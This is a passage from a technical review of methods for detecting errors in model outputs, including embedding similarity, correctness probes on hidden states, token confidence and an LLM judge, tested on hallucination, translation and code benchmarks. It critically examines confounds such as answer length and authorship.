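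All these experiments concern what a passage is about, and a false step usually shares its topic with the correct version.

### Long texts become more alike

Embeddings also tend to move closer together as texts get longer. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same 20,000 online comments to different lengths. For BGE, a widely used encoder, average similarity rose from 0.452 with the first 10 words to 0.612 with the first 150.

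*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) attributes the poorer performance of embeddings on longer texts to this crowding. The crowding also makes the embeddings of long texts differ systematically from those of short ones.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that varied content does more damage than length. They prove that if k sentence vectors of length one have an average cosine distance C from one another, their average distance from the pooled vector is

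1 − √(1 − (k − 1)C/k)

For ten sentences with C = 0.4, the distance is 0.2. Raising k to 100 increases it only to 0.22, while raising C to 0.8 with ten sentences increases it to 0.47.

A sentence can be similar to the pooled vector and still have little influence on it. In a 100-sentence text on one topic, every sentence can be similar to the mean because they share that topic, but replacing one sentence changes only one of the 100 embeddings being averaged. If an altered fact moves its sentence's embedding by 0.13, the typical distance in Adeola's near-copies, the mean moves by 0.0013.

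Gao and colleagues also tested real encoders by lengthening sentences from scientific abstracts. Adding nine random sentences brought the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating the original sentence ten times. They then used the original sentences as search queries. Repetition almost never changed the top result, but when each text contained two different sentences, the top result stayed the same only about 70% of the time. Part of this drop is an artefact, because when the two sentences are neighbours, nearly every sentence appears in two texts and only one counts as correct.

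A classifier can still work when embeddings are crowded together, because it can reweight the dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that the average distance between sentences was about 0.2 in one encoder and 0.8 in another, although the two perform comparably in practice. A classifier has trouble mainly when the differences between embeddings reflect topic, wording or length.

### Errors that a trace corrects

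In the cases so far, one false step has meant a wrong answer, but real traces contain redundancy. A model may make a mistake, notice it when checking the result, and correct it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels the original step incorrect even if the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer.

In the earlier example, 20 steps with a 2% chance of error each gave a 33% chance of at least one false step. If the model repairs half of its errors, each step has a 1% chance of causing a lasting error, and the final answer is right with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. About 45% of the traces that contain a false step would still end correctly. A classifier that rejected every trace with a false step would therefore predict final answers poorly, because it would reject many traces that end correctly.

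This helps pooling a little, because the embedding does not need to preserve errors that the model has repaired. But the classifier must distinguish a repaired error from an unrepaired one, and the difference may be a single sentence near the end. If the finding about first steps in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* holds generally, models also recover from early errors less often than the example assumes.

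### Comparing whole answers with one another

Whole-answer embeddings are more useful when a system has several answers to the same question. In *CheckEmbed*, Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) ask a language model the same question several times, embed each answer as a single vector, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. A high average with little spread means the answers agree. As a rule of thumb, they trust an answer if the average is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05. The method needs no labels or trained classifier.

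All the answers are about the same topic, so topic contributes little to the differences between them. If the model is guessing, its made-up details will often differ from one answer to the next. Together they can make a visible difference, even if each detail would be hard to detect in one embedding.

Besta and colleagues tested CheckEmbed on 238 generated biographies in which people had marked the accuracy of each sentence. With the best encoders, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the human marks, compared with 0.74 for a slower method that checks consistency sentence by sentence and 0.39 for GPT-4o as a judge. CheckEmbed's comparison step was 30 to 300 times faster than the alternatives, and its accuracy levelled off at about eight answers.

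A vector for a whole answer can miss small errors. In one test of CheckEmbed, a model wrote summaries of legal documents with 1 to 10 deliberate factual mistakes. CheckEmbed's scores clearly separated these from correct summaries only when there were more than five mistakes. With scientific descriptions, however, a single mistake was enough to separate them.

Checking for agreement also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If all eight Carnot answers use Celsius, their embeddings will be nearly identical and the method will assign high confidence. Two valid proofs that take different routes, however, may look inconsistent. The method also takes a lot of compute for long reasoning, since eight traces of 6,000 tokens add up to 48,000 generated tokens.

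### Scoring each step

A more direct remedy is to split the trace into steps, score each one, and use the worst score for the whole trace. In the earlier example with one false step, keeping the highest error signal instead of averaging raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99 for 4 steps, from 0.74 to 0.97 for 20, and from 0.56 to 0.90 for 300. The AUROC still falls as traces get longer because each correct step is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in 95% of correct 300-step traces.

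In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) tested a version of this idea on 8,000 traces, half of which ended in a wrong answer. They split each trace at words such as "So" and "Wait", embedded every step with a small text encoder, and linked steps that seemed to support or contradict one another. They then used a neural network to predict from the resulting graph whether the final answer was correct.

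On traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the graph method was 88.8% accurate for programming problems and 76.8% for graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.6% and 67.1% for a classifier that used only the length of the trace. On competition mathematics, the graph method scored 69.9%, below the 74.1% for length alone. Replacing the embeddings with data about each step's place in the graph lowered average accuracy to 53%, so the text of the steps mattered. The experiment did not test a single embedding of the whole trace, so it is unclear how much splitting the trace into steps contributed.

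Splitting a trace into steps has several drawbacks. Building the graph took up to three minutes per trace on one GPU. A step also loses its context when an encoder processes it alone, since "so x = 5" is neither right nor wrong without the preceding lines. Restoring that context requires encoding the same text repeatedly. For a trace of 300 steps with 20 tokens each, embedding every step with all earlier ones takes about 900,000 input tokens, 150 times the length of the trace. A language model that processes text from left to right avoids this repetition because one pass produces a hidden state at the end of every step.

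Producing the labels often takes the larger share of the compute. For one type of label, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) has a model continue the solution ten times from each step and records how often it reaches the correct answer. The training data came from 10,828 questions with three traces each. At 20 steps per trace, that would be about 6.5 million continuations. These labels also measure the chance of eventual success, which may be high even after a wrong step if the model tends to recover.

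Jia and colleagues avoid step labels by training only on whether the final answer is correct. They fine-tune a language model to estimate, from its hidden state after each step, the probability p_t that the trace so far contains an error. They then average these estimates with weights proportional to exp(p_t/α). A large α gives an ordinary average and a very small one gives the maximum. For 19 estimates of 0.05 and one of 0.95, the ordinary average is 0.095, while α = 0.2 gives 0.79. Training with the plain maximum failed in their preliminary tests because the model learned to make a useful estimate only at the end of the trace, based on the whole solution, so its estimates did not show which step was wrong.

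## Controlled comparisons of accurate text and plausible errors

If a small factual error barely changes an embedding, a false answer should be hard to tell from an accurate one on the same subject but easy to detect when it is about a different subject. Sinha (2025) tested both cases in *The Semantic Illusion*, which tried to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question using relevant documents that the system has found. Hallucinations here are answers that the documents do not support.

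### Setting a threshold on similarity

Sinha embedded each answer and each retrieved document with an encoder called BGE-base and computed

S = 1 − max cos(e_r, e_d)

where e_r is the embedding of the response, e_d is that of a document, and the maximum is over all the documents. An answer with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest document scores 0.1, and a higher score is more suspicious. The main experiments average this score with two others. One comes from an entailment model, which estimates whether a document implies each sentence of the answer, and the other is the share of words in the answer that have no close match in the documents.

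The threshold comes from false answers alone. For HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and false answers, Sinha sorted the scores of 629 false answers and took the 32nd lowest as the threshold. Only 31 of them fall below it, so the rule flags about 95% of these answers and should flag about 95% of new false answers of the same kind. This technique, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees nothing about accurate answers. The false positive rate measures what happens to those:

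false positive rate = accurate answers flagged as false / all accurate answers

A detector that ignored the text and flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the false ones and have a false positive rate of 95%.

### Swapped answers and plausible errors

| Dataset | False answers | Share caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
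| HaluEval | Plausible errors written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 containing errors | 96.5% | 50% |

For Natural Questions, Sinha made false answers by swapping answers between questions on the same broad topic. The false answers scored 0.493 on average, compared with 0.110 for the correct answers, and the two groups' scores did not overlap.

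On HaluEval, the rule flagged every accurate answer. Sinha got the same result with embedding similarity alone and with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large. A reranker had a false positive rate of 99%, and a combination of two entailment models had a rate of 57%.

The other two results are less certain. The RAGTruth test had only 65 accurate answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.2% to 94.5%, so the detector may have been little better than random flagging. The 50% on WikiBio is much better than random, because a random detector that caught 96.5% of the false biographies would also flag 96.5% of the accurate ones. But that 50% is based on at most about 19 accurate biographies, since about 92% of the 238 contain errors.

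Sinha attributes the difference between the WikiBio and HaluEval results to the kind of error. In a manual check of 30 examples from each dataset, 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented biographical facts, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. False texts have higher average scores than accurate ones on both WikiBio (0.162 versus 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 versus 0.302), although Sinha writes that the direction reverses between the two. The larger gap on WikiBio is consistent with Sinha's explanation.

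To check whether the HaluEval errors were detectable, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini the documents and answers and asked for a one-word verdict. It flagged 7% of the accurate answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. The combined score, with its threshold raised to catch the same 67%, flagged an estimated 78% of the accurate answers. The text therefore contains enough information to find many of the errors. Sinha also makes the much stronger claim that embeddings cannot access this information.

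### What the threshold leaves untested

The experiment uses a fixed rule that treats low similarity as a sign of error, rather than a trained quality classifier. A classifier could reweight the embedding dimensions or learn that high similarity indicates an error.

Sinha's own figures suggest that this second option would work better on HaluEval. As the threshold rises, the combined score catches fewer false answers, but the false positive rate stays above the catch rate:

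| False answers caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 94.3% | 100% |
| 90.6% | 99.5% |
| 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 67% (target) | about 78% |

Random flagging would make the two columns equal, so this detector does worse than chance. The answers with the lowest scores, which should be the safest, are disproportionately false. Reversing Sinha's rule at the last setting would give a weak signal, flagging about 33% of the false answers and 22% of the accurate ones.

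In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) deliberately counted high similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination. Using a small encoder, they detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.736 on HaluEval's question-answering task, 0.656 on dialogue and 0.528 on summaries. They explain that ChatGPT wrote the false answers to be plausible, so these often resemble the source more closely than the accurate answers do.

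In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) scored each answer by dividing the angle between the answer and question embeddings by the angle between the answer and source embeddings. A score below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the source. On 10,000 HaluEval question-answering examples, accurate answers averaged 1.180 and false ones 0.910, and the average AUROC across five encoders was 0.805.

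Embeddings can separate many of HaluEval's accurate and false answers even without a trained classifier. But this separation could have little to do with accuracy, because the two groups also differ in length and authorship.

### Length and authorship in HaluEval

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, its correct answer and some relevant facts, and told it to write a false answer that sounded plausible. ChatGPT produced two versions and selected the more convincing one. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote these false answers on request, so they may differ from the mistakes a model makes when asked for a correct answer, although Sinha calls them real hallucinations.

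The prompt also allowed the false answer to be about five words longer than the correct one. According to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), most of HaluEval's accurate answers are short names and most of the false ones are long sentences. Counting the words in the answer gives an AUROC of 0.970. The length difference may also explain Marín's result, since a full sentence can repeat much more of the question than a name can.

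Word choice is almost as informative. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.966 for a classifier that uses only the answer's words, ignoring their order. People wrote HaluEval's correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones, so such a classifier could succeed by recognising whether a person or a model wrote the answer.

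A classifier trained on answer embeddings could probably use the same cues, and might then score close to 0.97 on the answers where Sinha's rule had a false positive rate of 100%. Neither result would settle whether the embedding represents the facts.

Chundru and Biswas (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier on the question, source and answer together, but did not freeze the underlying language model. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers caught. On HaluEval's question-answering task, F1 was 0.97 with the source and 0.96 without it. They suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers, but length alone could explain nearly all of the result. On summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 without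 the source, so the classifier did use the source for that task.

The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.515 on biomedical claims from another dataset, SciFact, where it labelled nearly every claim a hallucination. Chundru and Biswas attribute this to unfamiliar vocabulary and phrasing. A classifier that had learned to associate full sentences with hallucination would also behave this way.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* removes one of these cues, length, by keeping equal numbers of accurate and false HaluEval answers at every word count. This lowers the AUROC for length to 0.500 but leaves only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers.

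Length is sometimes a legitimate clue to correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two language models answered ordinary factual questions, and their incorrect answers tended to be longer. Length alone predicted incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other. A classifier that learned from HaluEval how much weight to give length would give it too much for answers like these.

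Trained detectors have also struggled when an answer's wording reveals little about whether it is correct. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a baseline using only word overlap had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.5 on RAGTruth. All 22 detection methods they tried on RAGTruth, including trained probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The test set had only about 100 answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest signal.

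### Similarity between a text and its translation

*Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary commercial translations to examine whether the similarity between a source text and its translation could identify translations that need human review. The sample contained 10,000 segments from six customer accounts at the translation company Welocalize. Most source texts were in English, and the translations covered 38 languages. Human reviewers had judged 41.1% of the translations acceptable.

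Zaikis and colleagues embedded each source and translation separately with Google's Gemini encoder. Cosine similarity mostly fell between 0.94 and 0.99, averaging 0.951 for acceptable translations and 0.947 for the rest. The AUROC was 0.627. They explain that even a poor translation usually keeps the topic, the names and most of the meaning, while a wrong number or a missing "not" changes the embedding very little.

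The AUROC is low because the scores of acceptable and other translations overlap, not because the range of scores is narrow. If every acceptable translation scored exactly 0.951 and every other one 0.947, the AUROC would be 1. Stretching the scores over a wider range left the AUROC at 0.627 because it doesn't change their order. Zaikis and colleagues also removed a few dimensions with unusually large average values. The five largest contributed about a quarter of the total similarity, but they added nearly the same amount to every score, so removing them hardly affected the ranking.

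The researchers trained a set of decision trees on 7,000 segments, using cosine similarity and surface features of the text, and tested it on the other 3,000. This model raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.751. In the account where automatic approval worked best, the share of words the system could accept without review rose from 14.4% to 34.8%. Surface features together contributed more to the predictions than similarity did.

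Some of this improvement may come from recognising the type of text. The share of acceptable translations ranges from 27.4% in one account to 78.2% in another, and the training and test sets draw on the same six accounts. A model that could identify the account from surface features would rank translations better than chance even if it detected no errors.

Cosine similarity was also not much worse than a specialised tool, a model from the COMET family trained on human ratings of translations, which had an AUROC of 0.631 on the same data. COMET uses the differences between the two embeddings in each dimension, so its low score suggests that the task itself is hard. The decision trees received only the similarity score from the embeddings, in its original and rescaled forms, so it is unknown how well a classifier trained on the full embeddings of these segments would perform.

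### A detector based on embedding distances

Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, report that distances between embeddings can identify hallucinated answers with 66% accuracy. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before this period and Llama 3's extended past it, so the researchers labelled every Llama 2 answer as hallucinated and every Llama 3 answer as genuine.

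Their method extracts keywords from each answer and turns them into an embedding. From the training answers, it estimates how the distances between pairs of answers are distributed within each group. It then measures the distances from a new answer to all the training answers and assigns it to the group whose distribution fits better. The best result used one keyword per answer, eight training answers per question from each model, and the distance

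d(x, y) = (√|x₁ − y₁| + √|x₂ − y₂| + … + √|x_m − y_m|)²

where m is the number of dimensions. Compared with ordinary Euclidean distance, this gives more weight to many small differences and less to a few large ones.

With equal numbers of answers from each model, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the distances contain some signal. But 66% is an optimistic estimate because it is the best result from many settings that the researchers compared on the test answers. Other settings in their main comparison gave accuracies from 47% to 63%. The test answers also respond to the same 64 questions as the training answers.

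A larger problem is that the labels correspond exactly to which model wrote each answer. If Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose different words, the method can tell their answers apart whether or not they are true. Ricco and colleagues observe that answers from one model tend to be closer together than answers from different models, and they acknowledge that some of the Llama 3 answers may be false. A better test would compare accurate and false answers from the same model. The translation study gives stronger evidence of a small quality signal, because its labels come from human judgements of each translation.

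### Errors on and off the subject

Similarity checks work best on errors that change what the answer is about. Sinha's swapped answers are the clearest example, and a similarity check could also detect when a system retrieves the right document but answers a different question. It may also detect large fabrications, such as those in the GPT-3 biographies, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Marín proposes that detection depends on whether the false answer borrows vocabulary from another subject. To test this, Marín took false answers that a non-expert wrote from memory to 212 questions and paired them with accurate answers of similar length. One false answer describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as a way to correct protein folding. It uses terms such as "chaperones" and "refolding", which move its embedding away from that of an accurate answer. Another, about the tax rules for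 a type of American retirement account, invents a 15% withdrawal tax but uses the same financial terms as a correct answer would. Marín expects errors like this to be much harder to detect.

In the extreme case, the error is a single wrong name, as when a model asked for the capital of Australia replies "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Both are Australian cities and suit the question equally well, so Marín predicts that their positions relative to the question will not reveal which is correct. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis, without a general proof. The hypothesis concerns angles between embeddings, so a classifier trained on enough facts about capitals could still learn to tell the two cities apart.

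## Controlled comparisons of correct and faulty code

Programs allow stricter comparisons than prose, because a researcher can change one character, run both versions and see whether the behaviour changes. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, provides a good example. Its task 121 asks for the sum of the odd values at the even positions of a list. Python numbers positions from 0, so the right answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 5 + 7 = 12. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) show a language model's attempt at this task in *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* With shorter names, it is:

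```python
def solve(values):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(values), 2):
        if values[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += values[i]
    return total
```

The loop starts at position 1 and moves two places at a time, so it checks only the 8 and the 1. It skips the 8, which is even, and returns 1.

Replacing `range(1` with `range(0` fixes the program without changing its names, layout or topic. This small edit has a large effect because the starting number determines every position the loop visits. In a mean-pooled embedding, that number is one token among perhaps 60. If only its vector changed, the mean would move by at most 0.033R under the bound given earlier. An encoder's layers can spread the change to other tokens, but they don't necessarily represent its effect on the output.

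The benchmark's own solution is a single line with different names and no running total. The faulty loop looks quite unlike this solution but is almost identical to another correct program. An encoder that mainly represents appearance would wrongly place the faulty loop close to that program and the two correct programs far apart.

### Encoder tests on pairs of programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of comparison in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*. They started from POJ-104, a dataset of 104 programming tasks with 500 solutions each, and had two GPT models write variants of the programs. Some variants kept the original's behaviour and others changed it, and each group included variants that looked like the original and variants that did not. The researchers checked behaviour by running the variants on test inputs, and appearance with CodeBLEU, which scores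 how much two programs overlap in text and structure.

They then embedded each program with BGE-M3, a general-purpose text encoder, and counted a pair as equivalent if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.6. The table gives the share of pairs this rule classified correctly, before and after further training of the encoder.

| Variant | Test pairs | No further training | Trained on POJ-104 | Trained on generated variants |
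|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar, same behaviour | 538 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looks different, same behaviour | 533 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looks different, different behaviour | 548 | 3.8% | 29.6% | 84.5% |
| Looks similar, different behaviour | 813 | 0.2% | 14.9% | 74.3% |

Li and colleagues label these scores F1, but they match plain shares of correct answers. The lowest, 0.0025, is 2 of 813 pairs.

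Without further training, BGE-M3 scored perfectly on different-looking programs with the same behaviour, but this means very little because the rule classified almost every pair as equivalent. The threshold came from another dataset, and a higher one would have detected more of the pairs that behave differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well BGE-M3 ranks equivalent pairs above the others.

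Training on the generated variants helped a great deal, so an encoder can learn to represent behaviour when its training examples require it. A second encoder, bge-en-icl, improved from 2.9% to 56% on the look-alike programs and from 39% to 97.5% on a version of the test built from HumanEval. These gains may not carry over fully to new tasks, since variants of the same task could appear in both the training and test sets. The look-alikes were also easier to tell apart than most bugs, because the GPT models had instructions to give them a completely different function, whereas the faulty loop above still adds up odd values from alternate positions.

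Harmless edits matter too, because a classifier has to distinguish faults from the other ways programs differ. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 300 C++, Java and Python programs without changing what they do. They kept 4,500 rewrites that passed 100 tests each and measured how far each one moved the program's embedding in 14 encoders.

In every encoder, light changes to names, comments and spacing moved the embedding 1.9 to 4.4 times as far in cosine distance as light rewrites of loops and branches. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, average similarity to the original was 0.972 after the first kind of change and 0.990 after the second. Many bugs are in loops and branches, the part of a program to which encoders may respond least. However, the study included no faulty programs, and a loop change that introduces a bug could move the embedding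 more than a harmless one.

Sun and colleagues also trained small neural networks on frozen embeddings to identify which of 50 programmers wrote a piece of code. The best encoders reached an F1 score of 0.99 on C++, averaged over the programmers. These embeddings preserve personal style, so a quality classifier could use style to predict correctness if one programmer's code were correct more often than another's.

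Encoders differed sharply in whether they grouped programs more strongly by problem or by author. Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed a solution to the same problem in another programming language among a program's ten nearest neighbours 99% of the time, but another program by the same author only 32% of the time. For llama-embed-nemotron-8b, the figures were 14% and 97%. Across all 14 encoders, the two abilities had a correlation of −0.93. Choosing an encoder that groups programs by problem would reduce the influence of style, but it might also place a failed attempt at task 121 next to a correct one.

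### A correctness direction in hidden states

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues looked for a signal of correctness in the hidden states of a language model as it reads a program. They paired a correct program with a failing one for each task and gave the model each program together with the task description. At every layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token and subtracted that of the failing program from that of the correct one:

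d = h_correct − h_failing

They then subtracted the average difference from each d and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction v along which the results varied most. A new program with hidden state h receives the score

s = h · v

with the sign of v chosen so that correct programs tend to score higher. This is a simple probe with one weight per dimension. The researchers used separate validation tasks to choose the layer.

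To test the probe, they gave it four programs per task: the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other language models. The probe succeeded if the reference solution scored highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. They used 151 tasks from HumanEval and 457 from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks call libraries such as numpy and pandas. The table gives the range of results across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

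| How the model's choice was measured | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the program's tokens | 21–37% | 5–6% |
| Stated confidence on seven levels | 7–41% | 25–38% |
| Probability of answering "True" when asked if the code is correct | 7–27% | 24–41% |
| Correctness direction, fitted on the same benchmark | 41–61% | 50–56% |

They also fitted directions on other sets of programs. The best direction for each model and benchmark had an accuracy between 41% and 63%. On task 121, CodeLlama gave the faulty loop a higher probability than the reference solution, and it did not state higher confidence in the reference either. The direction, however, correctly ranked the reference above the faulty loop.

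These comparisons have a weakness similar to HaluEval's. The correct candidate was always the reference solution, and the incorrect ones were always written by language models, so a probe could do well by detecting whether a language model wrote the code. The models strongly preferred programs written by other language models over the references (the 5–6% in the first row), which suggests that such differences are easy to detect.

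A second experiment avoided this problem by having each model write all ten candidate programs for a task itself. The direction then selected one. With directions fitted on HumanEval, the selected program was correct 56% of the time on average, compared with 54% for random selection. The effect varied widely between models, raising Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate from 64.5% to 85.1% but lowering OpenCoder's from 76.9% to 63.6%.

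On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on the same benchmark did slightly worse than random selection for all four models. Few programs were correct, so the differences amount to three to eight tasks out of 367. Directions fitted on a small set of synthetic programs did better, averaging 59.5% on HumanEval and beating random selection on BigCodeBench for three of the four models. The hidden states seem to contain some information about correctness, but much less than the first experiment suggests.

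### Varying the method

The first study used only one way of extracting the direction. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried many more with the same four models. They varied the method of computing the direction (2 options), the position of the hidden state (2), the prompt for fitting (3), the prompt for testing (2), the source of the fitting data (3), the benchmark (2) and the model (4), which gives

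2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

Replacing PCA with a simpler method was the only choice that helped consistently on both benchmarks. The simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the failing programs from that of the correct ones. One possible reason it works better is that it keeps the difference that the pairs of correct and failing programs have in common. If every d is a correct program's hidden state minus a failing one's, subtracting the average d before PCA removes that shared difference.

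The best way to read the hidden states depended on the benchmark, even with the same models and method. With the simpler method and a plain prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71–77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65–75% compared with 50–64% for averaging.

The original method scored only 40–43% on BigCodeBench in this comparison, so the earlier range of 41–63% depends as much on the method as on the hidden states. But a developer cannot rely on the higher figures for a new task, because the best settings differed between benchmarks and accuracy fell when the fitting data came from elsewhere. The four candidates also came from the same sources as before, so a probe could still score higher by recognising the reference solution's style.

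### Pairs that differ only in a seeded fault

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues then tried to remove such incidental differences. They took each reference solution and introduced a single fault with one of 20 mutation operators, which are rules for making small edits to code. The operators fall into three groups:

- Six change arithmetic, comparisons or bitwise operations, for example by replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or `a == b` with `a != b`.
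- Five change variables and constants, for example by replacing 5 with 6 or one variable with another.
- Nine change control flow and logic, for example by deleting a statement, replacing `and` with `or`, making a condition always true or returning `None`.

Replacing a constant could produce the same fault as in task 121. The reference solution checks that a position divided by 2 leaves remainder 0, and changing the 0 to 1 selects the odd positions.

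The researchers applied the rules automatically, skipping edits that would obviously cause a crash, such as subtracting one string from another. They ran each edited program, or mutant, and kept only those that failed the benchmark's tests, which left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. The researchers then fitted directions on pairs of references and mutants, and compared them with directions fitted on references and language models' failed attempts. The table shows averages over the four models and over different prompts and hidden-state positions.

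| Fitted on references and | Tested on | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | New reference–mutant pairs | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Mutants | Choice among four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Failed attempts | Choice among four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction separated most references from their mutants but did worse than chance at choosing among real candidates. Its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 61.6% for directions fitted on failed attempts. Accuracy rose to 32.9% when the researchers used ordinary BigCodeBench candidates to choose the layer, so choosing the wrong layer accounted for about a third of the gap. Even with the best possible layer, accuracy was only 36.8%.

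They attribute the result to a mismatch between the two tasks. A mutant is a damaged copy of the reference, while a failed attempt is an independent program that may use a different algorithm and structure. Deleting a statement, the most common mutation on BigCodeBench, can leave an unused variable. A probe could learn to spot such oddities, but that would not help it detect a fluent program that consistently solves the wrong problem. The probe might even favour the failed attempts, since language models tend to write code that looks natural to other language models.

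The 56.7% also has a less favourable explanation. Directions fitted on failed attempts could reflect differences in authorship, which the mutants removed. If much of the original accuracy came from authorship, isolating the fault would lower the score even though it made the fitting data cleaner. The small gains in the earlier experiment, where every candidate had the same author, are consistent with this explanation.

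The researchers also tested whether the direction depended on surface details of the mutants. They had a language model rewrite the mutants with different names and structure, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way. Adding these to the fitting data barely changed the results, which were 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval. The rewrites were still derived from damaged references, so this test does not rule out either explanation.

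It is unclear why fault-only pairs worked almost as well as failed attempts on HumanEval. One possibility is that the failed attempts there came from models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, which may make more small mistakes like those that mutations introduce.

### Token confidence in failing programs

A language model also assigns a probability to each token as it writes a program. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether low probabilities reveal mistakes, using four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, the average token probability was 0.947–0.962 in passing programs and 0.935–0.956 in failing ones. The gap was at most 0.012 for any one model.

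On BigCodeBench, two of the models were more confident when they failed. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. The gap was larger for the least confident tenth of the tokens, at 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones. None of the 114 programs in which CodeLlama was most confident passed, although about seven would be expected to at its overall pass rate of 6.5%.

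Token probability measures how predictable the text is, and a program with the wrong plan can be just as predictable as one with the right plan. Once a model has written `range(1` in task 121, the rest of the loop is easy to predict. Even if the model gave the 1 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the average over 60 tokens would fall by only 0.0075.

The signal does have some value. On MBPP+, a set of 378 simpler Python tasks, CodeLlama solved 46% of all tasks but 66% of the tenth on which it was most confident. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 16 other signals, including disagreement among several generated programs. The best signal varied, and for each model it had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70 on MBPP+ and HumanEval. A language model's ratings of the programs had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.63.

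They also found that in many middle and later layers of the two models they examined, the hidden states of failing programs varied along more dimensions than those of passing programs. This difference could reflect something about correctness that is missing from the output probabilities. It could also reflect length, since a longer program has more token vectors, which can vary along more dimensions.

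### An LLM judge that accepts unparseable code

LLM judges can process the whole program without compressing it into one vector, but they can also miss small errors. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The programs came from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for approval by an LLM judge. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct received each problem, a reference solution and the program, and labeled the program correct or incorrect.

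In the original run, fewer than 1% of the answers from each model contained invalid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers, the original model's rate stayed at 0.4%, but it rose to 63% for the model trained on tests and 67% for the model trained on judge approval. Nearly all the errors were extra or mismatched closing brackets. Fetanat could not find the cause. A fault in the released files or in how the software loaded them could be responsible, so the increase is not evidence that the models learned to exploit their rewards.

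The damaged answers are still a useful test of the judge. It accepted 60.56% of the unparseable answers from the judge-trained model, compared with 83.35% of the parseable ones. To test the effect of a bracket directly, Fetanat added one to almost all of the original model's answers. The judge's acceptance rate fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, so it detected some of the damage but still accepted most of the broken programs. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

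The errors are harder to see in Pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k answers to a problem succeeds. With 128 answers per problem, the scores were:

| Model | Judge approval | Judge approval and valid syntax | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Trained on tests | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Trained on judge approval | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

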